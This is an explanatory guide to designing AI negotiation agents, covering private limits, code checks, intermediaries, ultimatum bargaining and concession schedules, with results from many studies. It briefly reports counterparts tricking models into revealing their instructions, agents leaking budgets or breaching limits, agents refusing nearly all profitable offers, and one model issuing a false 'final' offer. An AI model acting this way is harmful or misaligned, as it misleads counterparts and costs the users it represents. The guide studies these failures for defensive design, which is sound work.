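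Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for any deal beyond the limit but haven't tested it. An agent can also become too cautious. Qwen3-14B rarely sold at a loss at any stage, but the share of worthwhile sales it closed with GPT-4.1 as the buyer fell from 97% to 49% after imitation. A well-designed score would make breaches rarer but wouldn't eliminate them. Even at its best, Qwen3-8B sold at a loss once in every 200 to 400 negotiations where it should have walked away.

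### What a counterpart can do with the limit

An agent can keep to its limit and still lose most of the surplus by revealing it. Suppose the bicycle buyer is about to make a final offer and knows that the agent will accept $300 or more. He should offer $300, because the agent would reject anything lower and paying more wouldn't make acceptance more likely. At that price, he gains $100 and the user gains nothing.

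If he doesn't know the limit, he has to leave a margin for error. Say he thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from $250 to $350. An offer of p then succeeds with probability (p − 250)/100 and saves him 400 − p, so

expected gain = (400 − p)(p − 250)/100.

The buyer's expected gain is largest at p = 325, where it is $56.25. The user gets $325 instead of $300, so keeping her limit private is worth $25 to her. A rule against selling below $300 doesn't protect that $25, because an offer of $300 satisfies the rule.

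The shopping experiment shows how easily an agent reveals such a figure. When buyers overpaid, the seller had often asked early on about their budget. The buyer answered, the seller asked for a price near that amount even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer agreed. The researchers write that they had told buyers not to disclose the budget unless strictly necessary, but the instructions they published only prohibit the buyer from revealing its "internal thoughts or strategy". A model may not count a budget as either, so a designer should list the figures the agent must keep private.

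Listing the figures an agent must keep private won't stop every leak. MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's* notes that an agent explains itself in prose, so a number can slip out inside a sentence. The trade body's example system includes an automatic test that rejects a new version of the software if a private figure appears in the agent's text. A search for "300" would still miss "three hundred" or "$20 less than your last offer". A counterpart can also write messages meant to trick the model into repeating its instructions, so a designer should assume that anything the model can read may be revealed.

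The safest course is to keep the limit out of the model's instructions. Separate code sets the next offer at, say, $370, and the model only puts it into words. He et al. (2018) built a similar negotiator, with one component to choose the action and another to write the sentence. Bergemann et al. note that such designs made the language less flexible. A current language model can write more freely, but it still can't plan a clever trade unless it is told what the user is willing to give up.

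Keeping limits secret can also prolong a negotiation when no deal is possible. In Bergemann and colleagues' example of good conduct in that situation, a laptop seller says that it can't go below $1,100, the buyer says that it can't go above $850, and the buyer leaves. Stating both limits ended the negotiation at once, and neither side lost anything by it. But neither agent could have known beforehand that revealing its limit would be harmless.

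### Four ways to impose the limit

| Method | What it ensures | Main cost | Who can see the user's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit in the instructions | Nothing for certain | Occasional breaches and leaks | The model and the company that runs it |
| Offers only through tool calls | Both sides know which offers are binding | The counterpart must accept the format | The model and the company that runs it |
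| Code check before every commitment | No deal beyond the stated limit | A wrong limit blocks good deals | The user's software, and the model only if the designer allows it |
| Rule-based intermediary | No deal beyond either side's stated limit | Both sides must join and accept a fixed rule | The intermediary |

The first three methods work well together, because a code check needs offers in a form it can read. *AgenticPay*, another test environment for buyer and seller agents, lets them bargain in ordinary language and extracts their actions from the text. Extracting actions this way is good enough for research, but a check that protects real money shouldn't depend on a program's interpretation of a chat.

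### Checking every commitment in code

The model submits each offer or acceptance to a code check as a list of terms. The code calculates what those terms are worth to the user, compares the result with her current reservation value, and sends the offer or acceptance only if it passes. The model must have no other way to sign or pay.

Such a check takes very little programming. In Bergemann and colleagues' environment, the offer command checks only that the price is positive. They wanted to measure breaches, so they had reason not to block them. If the offer and acceptance commands had also rejected prices beyond the agent's limit, the loss-making sales could not have happened, however hard o3 bargained.

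The code has to check all the terms, not just the price. In the previous section, an offer of $325 with delivery, a repair promise and a week's wait was worth only $296 to the user. A check on the price alone would let it through.

The code also has to count commitments that are still open. Suppose a buyer wants one bicycle, and his agent offers $350 to each of two sellers. Each offer is below his $400 limit, but if both sellers accept, he owes $700 for two bicycles. MACH Alliance avoids the budget part of this problem by giving the buyer a total that all its current negotiations share, alongside a price ceiling of $94. A shared total wouldn't be enough for a buyer with $1,000 to spend, who could pay for both bicycles but wants only one. So the code should also reserve the purchase itself, which prevents the agent from making a second offer until the first has lapsed.

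If the model writes "I could do $280" in free conversation, the buyer may take it as an offer even though the model never submitted it to the check. The agent can say at the start that only formal offers count, and the code can block any message that names a price below the limit. Neither precaution fully prevents the problem, particularly on the phone.

The check's replies can leak the limit as well. If the code returns "refused, minimum $300", the model may repeat the figure. Returning only "not allowed" is better, but the model can still find the limit by submitting $280, $290 and $300 in turn and seeing where refusals stop. A counterpart might prompt this by asking for one small reduction after another. Capping the number of refused attempts reduces the problem, and letting the code choose the offers avoids it.

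With a code check, the user can keep her limit on her own side, so she doesn't have to trust the buyer or a third party, only whoever writes and runs the software. But the check is only as good as the limit it enforces, and it doesn't prevent poor deals above that limit. If the agent agrees to sell for $301 to a buyer who would have paid $390, the code allows the sale. It also wouldn't have helped the car dealer in the Camry example, whose agent sold above cost but gave away most of the profit.

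### Giving both limits to an intermediary

An intermediary can set the price so that the models don't have to. In the travel example from the first section, Cognizant's code set the price at $955, halfway between the buyer's ceiling of $1,000 and the seller's floor of $910. This price p maximizes (1,000 − p) × (p − 910). The product is 45 × 45 = 2,025 at $955, but only 60 × 30 = 1,800 at $940. Once the buyer's side has recorded her request and ceiling, nobody can change them, and she must approve the offer before the system sets the money aside and confirms the booking.

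If the ceiling were $900, which is below the floor, the code would report that no agreement is possible. Both sides would learn what the laptop agents learned, without revealing their limits to each other. Whether halfway is a fair price is a separate question. This approach helps keep agents within their limits because no language model on either side sets the price, so a persuasive model can't talk the other side past its limit.

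Cognizant acknowledges that the final price can reveal information about the private limits. With this rule, each side can usually calculate the other's limit from the price and its own limit. The seller can calculate the buyer's ceiling as 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000, unless the ceiling is above the catalogue price, because the code then uses the catalogue price instead. The buyer can calculate the seller's floor as 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910. She can do this without buying anything, because the offer arrives before she approves it. If three travel companies each return an offer, she can work out all three floors.

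This matters mainly if the two sides meet again, since the price of the current sale is already set. A seller that knows the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 can report a floor of $990 next time and receive $995.

A buyer could also search for a floor by raising her ceiling a little at a time. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a hotel-booking demonstration that restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking. This restriction makes the search harder, though a buyer might get round it by moving her dates by a day. It doesn't prevent her from calculating the floor from a single offer, and developers can read the rule in the public source code.

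A better formula can't remove all of these difficulties. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's limit is private, no procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal while making honesty the best policy, leaving neither side worse off and needing no outside subsidy, so a designer has to give up at least one of these. For instance, an intermediary could set the price of the bicycle at $350 based on past sales and ask each side only for a yes or a no. Neither side could gain by lying, and each would reveal only whether its limit was above or below $350. But a buyer with a limit of $340 would say no, even though he and the user could have shared a gain of $40.

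The intermediary must also be trustworthy. It holds both sides' limits, so a dishonest operator could sell them, and a break-in could expose every customer's limits at once. An operator that earns its fees from hotels has a reason to favour hotels. Cognizant expects such services would have to come from third-party companies that both sides trust, and warns that the intermediary could become a bottleneck for performance, availability and regulation. Cognizant's version also handles only price, and any change to the request requires a new deal.

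Cryptography could in principle let the two programs compute the $955 together without showing their limits to anyone. The price would still reveal the limits, but no company would store them.

A code check on the user's side is enough for the bicycle sale, and she can set it up without the buyer's consent. An intermediary makes more sense where the same firms often trade standard goods, can agree on an operator and would rather not pay for haggling. Such firms can also learn the most from each other's past prices, so they should choose a pricing rule that reveals less than the halfway price.

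## Handling take-it-or-leave-it offers

The buyer offers $320 for the bicycle and says he won't go higher. The user's minimum is $300, so the code check would let the agent accept, but the deal would give the user a gain of $20 and the buyer a gain of $80. In theory, the agent should accept if this is a single sale. Accepting such offers can become expensive, however, when the same agent will meet thousands of other buyers.

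### The answer for a single sale

Suppose the offer really is final, the two sides will never deal again and nobody else will learn how the sale ended. *Backward induction* solves this problem by starting from the last decision, here the agent's choice to accept or refuse. Accepting a price p gives the user p − 300 and refusing gives her nothing, so the agent should accept any price above $300.

The buyer decides before that. If he can work out the agent's answer, he is in the same position as the previous section's buyer, who knew the limit. He should offer $301, the lowest acceptable price in whole dollars, which gives the user $1 and him $99. By this standard, $320 is generous and the agent should take it. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a rule-based price-negotiating agent that follows the same logic, accepting any deal in the last round that leaves it a gain.

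Backward induction gives this answer only because it rules out empty threats. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any split can result from an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing its own plan alone. For example, the agent might plan to refuse everything below $350 and the buyer might plan to offer $350. Backward induction rejects this pair because the agent would want to drop its plan if the buyer offered $320, since refusing would cost the user $20 and gain her nothing. A human seller can always change her mind, but a designer can program the agent so that it cannot drop its plan.

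### How people answer low offers

Economists study this situation as the *ultimatum game*. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers (Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, lecture slides).

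*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum being divided, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% in a group of 21 people in Peru to 51% in a group of 11 in Japan, though groups that small are weak evidence about whole countries. Most of the experiments used small sums, with a median of $10. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake, but the share offered fell only slightly, by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums.

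According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40% or more of the total, while acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%. Proposers therefore earn the most by offering 40% to 50%. A proposer who uses backward induction and offers 1% usually gets nothing.

A model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt describes the refusals with one number. A responder who would get x while the proposer gets a larger amount y values the deal at

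x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much she dislikes being behind. With $100 to divide, she refuses any x below 100α/(1 + 2α). Typical estimates of α for people run from 0.6 to 1.0, as Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) note in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. These values put the lowest acceptable share between $27 and $33. A typical person selling the bicycle would therefore refuse $320 and hold out for about $330.

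*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) offers a different explanation, that people judge a division by asking what would happen if everybody acted that way. Someone who reasons like this won't propose a split she would refuse herself. If this is right, a person's offers are a clue to the lowest offer she will accept.

Two features of the experiments limit their use to a designer. The money is usually a windfall, which makes an even split the obvious choice. When researchers auctioned the two roles, so that players had paid for their positions, hardly any splits were even, and offers were closer to a third of the money. Responders also know exactly how much there is to divide, whereas the bicycle buyer doesn't know the user's limit. He may therefore accept a lopsided price without noticing, or refuse a fair one because he suspects it is lopsided.

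### How language models answer them

Many experiments have put language models in the responder's role. Albayaydh and Zhao, summarising this work, report that models tend to refuse low offers, as people do, unless they are told to maximise their own payoff. They also report that results vary with the model and the prompt.

Models vary enough in how they handle these offers to cause a problem. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed series of offers, first in the standard game and then in a version where refusing also earned points. In the second version, a model does best by refusing any offer worth less than it would get for refusing. Only one of the twelve set its threshold there. Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved them the wrong way. Three had no threshold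 at all, and one of these accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Two models refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns points.

One model had a threshold for accepting offers only when the payoffs were changed. It used the threshold people usually use, even though a different one would have suited the new payoffs. The paper treats such a threshold as memorised from accounts of human behaviour. A designer who tested this model only in the changed game might well conclude that it cared about fairness.

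Personality prompts don't fix this. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Oláh and colleagues (2025) collected about 400,000 decisions from 17 open models prompted with more or less selfish personalities. The models proposed fair splits 91% of the time at the least selfish setting and 17% at the most selfish, but as responders they accepted about 80% of offers whatever the personality. Telling an agent to be tough may therefore change what it proposes without changing what it accepts.

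Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, a small open model, accepted any positive offer, and that its own offers averaged 46% to 48% in games where the players had a stated gender. This combination would be costly for its user. The acceptances are hard to reconcile with their estimate of 0.454 for the model's α, which measures aversion to receiving less than the other player, because somebody with that α would refuse any share below 24%. The recorded acceptances are a better guide to how the model responds to offers than the estimate is.

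The code check would have stopped the model that took 10 points instead of 40. It wouldn't have helped the two models that refused nearly every offer, because refusing an offer doesn't break a limit. So the code that sets the agent's prices should also decide whether to accept final offers.

### When a refusal can pay for itself

The single-sale answer assumed that refusing has no later consequences. Suppose instead that the user repairs bicycles for a living and this buyer will want nine more. She has reason to think he'd offer $320 each time if she accepts now, and might switch to $350 if she refuses. Refusing costs her $20 today. If he does switch, she earns an extra $30 on each of the nine later sales, or $270 in total, so refusing is worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of changing his behaviour. With only one later sale, the chance would have to exceed about 67%.

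*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated ten rounds of the ultimatum game between 300 pairs of LLM agents with human-like profiles. The average offer fell by a third, from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals rose to 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%, although offers were still low at the end. The responders seem to have protested for a while and then given up. These were simulated people, but any proposer has the same incentive to keep testing a responder who gives in.

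An agent's designer has to consider how accepting a low offer affects later offers, even if each user sells only one bicycle. Few strangers know how a particular person haggles, but when the same program sells for thousands of users, buyers can share what they learn about it or test it with a $301 offer they don't intend to honour. Once they know that it accepts anything above the user's limit, they'll offer each user slightly more than they think her limit is. The acceptances therefore lower the price for all users, even though each one was right for that user at the time.

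People don't seem to hold such refusals against a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from the UK and the US, how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants judged a refusal by a machine acting for somebody no less appropriate than a refusal by a person. They were rating decisions in a game, so the result doesn't show whether a refused customer comes back.

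### Three policies for a $320 offer

The agent could accept every offer above $300, or refuse every offer below the even split of $350. Under a third policy, *graded refusal*, it accepts low offers some of the time, and less often the lower they are.

The idea behind graded refusal comes from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because anyone who could predict that it would accept would never offer it more. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would get 12 from the fair deal and so has no reason to seek this one.

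In the bicycle sale, a lower price always gives the buyer more than his fair $50, so the agent has to reduce his gain in some other way. Refusing at random does this. In later fiction, Yudkowsky turned the idea into a rule for ultimatums, which for the bicycle becomes

probability of accepting = just under 50 ÷ (the buyer's gain at his offer).

If the buyer offers $320, he would gain $80 from the deal, so the agent accepts with probability just under 50/80, say 62%. His expected gain is 0.62 × $80 = $49.60, slightly less than the $50 he could have had by offering $350. The user's expected gain is 0.62 × $20 = $12.40.

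| Final offer | User's gain if accepted | Buyer's gain if accepted | Agent accepts just under | User's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $350 | $50 | $50 | (always accepts) | $50 |
| $345 | $45 | $55 | 91% | $41 |
| $330 | $30 | $70 | 71% | $21 |
| $320 | $20 | $80 | 62.5% | $12 |
| $310 | $10 | $90 | 56% | $6 |

For the $320 offer alone, always accepting is best for the user. It gains her $20, compared with about $12 for graded refusal and nothing for flat refusal. The order changes if buyers know the agent's policy. A buyer then offers $301 to an agent that always accepts, but does best by offering $350 to an agent that uses either graded or flat refusal.

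So the choice depends on how many buyers will learn the policy. Suppose a share k of them do and choose their best offer, while the rest offer $320 whatever the agent does. Ignoring differences of a dollar or so, always accepting earns the user 20(1 − k) on average. Graded refusal earns 50k + 12.40(1 − k), which is more once k exceeds about 13%. Flat refusal earns 50k, which beats always accepting once k exceeds about 29%. For one user with a home-made agent, hardly any buyers will have learned the policy, so the agent should accept. For a popular product, it seems reasonable to expect 13% of buyers to learn it.

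Graded refusal also handles honest disagreement better. Say the buyer offers $345 because he thinks it is the fair price, perhaps after counting his bus fare. An agent that refuses everything below $350 loses a $100 surplus over a $5 difference. With graded refusal, the agent accepts about 91% of the time, and the user's expected gain is $41. People and programs will often disagree by this much, since there are several reasonable standards for a fair share.

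### What graded refusal needs to work

The agent must draw its random number once per buyer and keep the result. If it drew a new number for each offer, a buyer could keep repeating his $320 offer, and his chance of success within three attempts would be 1 − 0.38³, or about 95%. He could also come back under another name, which is harder to prevent.

To apply the rule, the agent needs a figure for the buyer's gain, which depends on a ceiling it can't see. Yudkowsky warns in his post that the calculation must include the other side's other opportunities. Suppose the buyer can get an equivalent bicycle for $370, not $400. Offering $350 then gains him $20, while offering $320 gains him $50 with probability 62%, or $31 on average, so the low offer is better for him. The agent would have to accept the low offer less than 40% of the time to deter it. The buyer also has a reason to lie about his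 ceiling. If he persuades the agent that it is $340, then $320 looks like an even split and the agent accepts at once.

The designer must also decide how far below $50 "just under" should be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post favoured no penalty, so that the buyer would gain exactly $50 from either offer. Another replied that a buyer who gains the same either way might as well choose the offer that hurts the user. A bigger penalty gives buyers a stronger reason to offer $350 but loses more deals with buyers who honestly disagree about the fair price. A penalty of one or two percentage points seems enough when the agent knows the buyer's ceiling well. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea to more players by giving each one a set of outcomes that it doesn't count as exploitation.

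Users may dislike random rejection more than theorists do. A user whose agent randomly rejects an offer worth $20 to them loses that gain so that other users get better offers. A designer who adopts this policy should tell users beforehand, and a user who is making a single sale has good reason to ask for the option of always accepting profitable offers.

### Committing the agent in advance

Flat and graded refusal both require the agent to turn down money that the user would like to have. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this can be a reason to send somebody else to bargain. If the user gives her representative instructions that are hard to change, and the buyer can see this, the buyer has to take them as given. A program suits this role well because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

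The agent's commitment to refuse low offers disappears if the user can override it. A buyer who knows that the agent will ask the user about a final offer of $320 can expect the user to say yes. The designer therefore has to choose between letting the agent consult the user about low final offers, which protects the user if the limit was set wrong, and having it refuse them in a way that buyers believe.

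Buyers also have to know about the instructions. *Unobserved Delegation* (Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai, 1997) examines what happens when they don't. If the buyer can't see what the user told her agent, changing the instructions doesn't change his offer. A secret order to refuse $320 then only loses her $20 whenever a buyer offers that amount. It costs her nothing if buyers already expect such orders and offer $350, but something has to create that expectation. A published policy might, if an outside auditor confirms that the agent follows it, and so might a long public record of refusals. Writing "I'm not authorised to go below $350" in the chat does little, since any agent can write that.

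The buyer can commit too. Suppose each side either instructs its agent to insist on $80 of the $100 surplus or leaves it flexible.

| | Buyer's agent flexible | Buyer's agent insists on $80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's agent flexible | $50 each | User $20, buyer $80 |
| User's agent insists on $80 | User $80, buyer $20 | No sale |

Insisting earns a side more than being flexible only if the other side is flexible. If both must choose without seeing the other's choice, the balanced outcome is that each insists 60% of the time. At that rate, insisting earns 0.4 × $80 = $32 and being flexible earns 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $20 = $32, so neither side can do better by changing. In 36% of cases both insist and the bicycle goes unsold. Each side earns $32 on average, but would earn $50 if both left their agents flexible.

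Moving first doesn't solve the problem, because both sides can try to do it. Graded refusal removes much of the temptation to try. A buyer who commits to $320 against an agent that uses graded refusal gains $49.60 on average, which is no better than offering $350. This works only if the agent gives the same answer whether or not the buyer claims that he can't change his offer.

### When "final" doesn't mean final

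Everything so far assumes that a refusal ends the talks. But in a chat, a buyer can write "final offer" and then make another one, so the agent has to weigh the $20 offered against what it could get by continuing.

Let q be the chance that the offer really is final, and suppose that the user can expect a gain of $50 if the talks go on. Making a counter-offer then has an expected gain of (1 − q) × $50. That exceeds $20 when 1 − q is above 0.4, so the agent should counter only if q is below 60%. In general, with a gain of g on offer and an expected gain of v from continuing, it should counter if

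q < 1 − g/v.

| Offer | Gain on the table | Counter if the chance that it is final is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $310 | $10 | 80% |
| $320 | $20 | 60% |
| $330 | $30 | 40% |
| $345 | $45 | 10% |

The value of v must account for the chance that later talks fail. If the agent expects to reach $350 but sees a 20% chance of ending without a deal, v is $40. It should then counter a $320 offer only if q is below 50%.

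A transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) shows a case where countering would have been a poor bet. Two agents were dividing $100, and one held firm at $43. The other agent's user had told it to accept $43 if the counterpart wouldn't take $42. The agent accepted, leaving its user $57, when a successful counteroffer could have gained only one more dollar. With g = 57 and v = 58 at best, countering would have made sense only if the chance that $43 was final was below 2%.

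Language models make false ultimatums too. In a negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 offered 34 "as a final reasonable middle ground", although it had written in its notes that the price would "leave room for final". It then misjudged the actual end of the negotiation and refused the last price, 26, which would have given it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so both got nothing.

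The best evidence about q is the protocol. If the rules allow six messages and this is the fifth, the offer is final whatever its wording. Without such a rule, the designer can estimate q from past negotiations. If the agent has countered 200 offers that buyers called final, and 50 of those buyers left, q is about 25% and the agent should counter at $320. The designer should count buyers with a real deadline separately, because a buyer whose train leaves in ten minutes is more likely to leave if countered. The designer should also keep the estimate up to date, since buyers may start leaving more often once they learn that the agent counters offers they call final.

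If the protocol lets the agent refuse an offer without ending the talks, the agent should refuse rather than walk out. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* never walks out, because refusing does at least as well and keeps the chance of a better offer. Once the buyer has repeated his price after a counter-offer, q is higher, and the agent can apply its policy for genuine final offers.

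### Making the final offer

Sometimes the user's agent makes the final offer, and LLM agents exploit that position when they know enough about the other side. In the six-message negotiations of *Who Should Know What?*, two copies of the same model bargained with each other. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those the agent raised its demand from its previous proposal. With only rough information, 5 of 30 reached a final offer, and the agent raised its demand in 2 of them. Five cases are too few for a firm comparison, but the full-information result is another reason to keep the user's limit private.

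Usually the agent won't know the buyer's ceiling and has to price against a range, like the buyer in the previous section who didn't know the user's limit. If the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $500, the same method gives, for a final price of p,

user's expected gain = (p − 300)(500 − p)/200.

The user's expected gain is largest at p = 400, halfway between her limit and the highest possible ceiling. At that price, half of the buyers accept and each acceptance gives her $100, so the expected gain is $50.

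The other half of the buyers refuse, although any with a ceiling above $300 could have made a worthwhile deal. The average ceiling is $400, so the available surplus averages $100. Sales at $400 capture $75 of it on average, $50 for the user and $25 for the buyer, and the remaining $25 is lost.

| Final price | Buyers who accept | User's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Surplus lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
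| $350 | 75% | $37.50 | $56.25 | $6.25 |
| $375 | 62.5% | $46.88 | $39.06 | $14.06 |
| $400 | 50% | $50.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| $425 | 37.5% | $46.88 | $14.06 | $39.06 |
| $450 | 25% | $37.50 | $6.25 | $56.25 |

The user's gain changes little near the best price. Asking $375 instead lowers her average gain by about $3 but raises the chance of selling the bicycle from 50% to 62.5%. A designer who isn't sure of the range should therefore lean towards the lower price, particularly if a failed sale annoys users more than the calculation allows for.

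An agent can price its offers well and still have many of them refused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the other players often refused their aggressive proposals. The language models preferred conciliatory proposals, which other language models usually accepted. A designer who chose among these agents by the number of deals they closed would therefore overlook the highest earners.

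The best price is lower when the buyers are human, because some will refuse a deal that leaves them only a little better off. Suppose each buyer knows the user's limit of $300 and insists on at least 30% of the surplus. A buyer with ceiling v then accepts p only if v − p is at least 0.3(v − 300), that is, if v is at least (p − 90)/0.7. At $400, the share who accept falls from 50% to 29%, and the user's expected gain falls to about $29. The best price is then $370, at which half the buyers accept and her expected gain is $35. Few buyers will know her limit, so the right price probably lies between $370 and $400.

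People may also demand more from a machine. In an experiment with 3,552 participants, people behaved less fairly and cooperatively when ChatGPT decided for the other player (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). According to Niszczota and Antoniou, these participants also raised the lowest offer they would accept when a language model made the offer. In their own study, participants thought it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's.

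The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* adjusts for this by offering people at least 37% of the sum being divided, other agents at least 26%, and opponents of unknown type at least 32%. With the running example's $100 surplus, those minimums would cap the bicycle's price at $363 for a human buyer, $374 for a software agent, and $368 when the seller can't tell which it is facing. The figures come from one agent built for a particular set of games, so designers should replace them with minimums based on refusal rates from their own agent's sales as soon as there are enough.

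## Making offers and concessions over several rounds

A buyer who refuses one price usually names another. Suppose the user's agent advertises the bicycle at $450, the buyer offers $250, and they have ten rounds to agree. The agent needs rules for lowering its price and for accepting an offer. Economists have worked out what two fully informed bargainers would do. An agent can't use that answer directly, but it shows what gives a side power when bargaining lasts several rounds.

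### How patience affects the price

Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers allows any number of rounds. A gain one round from now is worth d1 times as much as the same gain today to the side that proposes first, and d2 times as much to the other side. With d = 0.9, each round of waiting reduces the gain's value by a tenth. Both sides know both numbers and both sides' limits.

The key step is that a proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and waiting a round. Let x be the share that the first side keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second side keeps when it proposes. Then

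1 − x = d2 × y and 1 − y = d1 × x.

Replacing y in the first equation with 1 − d1 × x gives

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1 × d2).

If both numbers are 0.9, the side that offers first keeps 0.1/0.19, or 53%. The user's agent would ask $353, and the buyer would accept at once because the $47 he gains is worth as much to him as $53 a round later. If the user's number is 0.95 and the buyer's is still 0.9, her share rises to 69%.

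| User's d | Buyer's d | Price if the user proposes first | Price if the buyer proposes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $353 | $347 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | $369 | $366 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | $334 | $331 |

Being the more patient side is worth much more here than going first, which gains a few dollars. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites a study of over 25 million real eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers also paid lower prices.

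Language models also behave roughly as the bargaining model predicts when they know both sides' limits. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item, with the seller making the first offer. The seller took about 78% of the surplus when the instructions described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, and about 63% when they described both as patient. Those shares correspond to d = 0.28 and d = 0.59, so the first mover's advantage shrank as patience rose, as the bargaining model predicts.

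The formula is a poor guide for a sale by chat, though, because nobody can measure a stranger's patience precisely enough to use it. A round takes seconds, so the patience numbers for both sides are very close to 1, and tiny differences between them change the result a lot. With 0.999 for the user and 0.99 for the buyer, the user's agent should ask $391. With the numbers swapped, it should ask $309.

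Arnold (2026) had this problem with an agent built for a bargaining competition, described in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*. When the numbers were close to 1, the formula could set the agent's demand at the whole sum or nothing, so Arnold restricted the share to between 30% and 70%, which for the bicycle would be $330 to $370. The agent also estimated its opponent's d from the opponent's demands. A single odd demand once moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, which turned a fair opening into a large concession, so Arnold made the estimate change less after each offer. In tests against simulated opponents, replacing the estimates with fixed assumptions hardly changed the agent's results in the two bargaining games, so a designer can reasonably leave the estimation out of a first version.

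### Conceding by the clock

Most practical agents follow a timetable instead. The usual formula comes from the 1998 work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings. For a seller it is

price = floor + (1 − t^(1/β)) × (opening price − floor),

where t is the fraction of the rounds used so far and β sets the shape. With β = 1 the price falls steadily. With β below 1 the agent holds firm and concedes late, a style that researchers call Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer. With β above 1 it concedes early. For a bicycle opened at $450 with a floor of $300 and ten rounds, the prices are:

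| Round | Late (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Early (β = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $450 | $435 | $355 |
| 3 | $450 | $405 | $332 |
| 5 | $445 | $375 | $319 |
| 7 | $425 | $345 | $310 |
| 9 | $361 | $315 | $303 |
| 10 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

The value of 5 is rather extreme. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) used 0.2 for its late conceder and 2 for its early one. The early conceder would be at $344 in round five. Some papers reverse these labels, so anyone copying a formula should check the price it gives halfway through the negotiation.

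The effect of the shape depends on how the other side moves. Suppose the buyer raises his offer steadily from $250 to his $400 limit over the same ten rounds. His offers meet the agent's at about $350 if the agent also concedes steadily, at $379 if it concedes late, and at $321 if it concedes early. Conceding late gets the agent the highest price against this buyer, but the buyer's designer can do the same calculation. If both sides concede late, they are still $22 apart after round nine and depend on the last round for a deal, so any misunderstanding or early exit costs them the whole $100.

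### What late concession costs in practice

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, measured this trade-off with simulated freight brokers, who want to pay trucking companies as little as possible. They tested each strategy in 21,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds, against five types of programmed trucking company. Savings are a percentage of the broker's price range, and failed negotiations count as zero savings in the last column.

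| Concession | Agreements | Saving per agreement | Saving per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 72% | 48% |
| Steady (β = 1) | 68.4% | 69% | 47% |
| Early (β = 2) | 72.3% | 64% | 46% |

Conceding late gets better prices but loses deals, and the two effects almost exactly cancel out. How late an agent should concede therefore depends on what its user loses, beyond the missed saving, when a negotiation fails. A broker who fails to find a truck may lose a customer, so the broker's agent should concede earlier. A seller whose reservation value already accounts for the next buyer loses nothing extra when this one leaves, so her agent can concede later.

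Nguyen and his co-authors propose choosing β automatically, so that the broker concedes early when the price range is narrow and late when it is wide. The results are weaker than the paper suggests. On narrow ranges, their rule reached agreement in 68.4% of negotiations and saved 62%, but a fixed β of 2 did better on both measures.

Brokers that concede on a fixed timetable do badly against stubborn opponents. One type of trucking company barely conceded and left after round eight unless the broker had moved most of the way toward its offer. Brokers that conceded late or steadily never reached a deal with it, and those that conceded early did so in only 10.8% of cases. A strategy that copied the other side's concessions and occasionally made an extra one reached a deal in 26.1% of cases.

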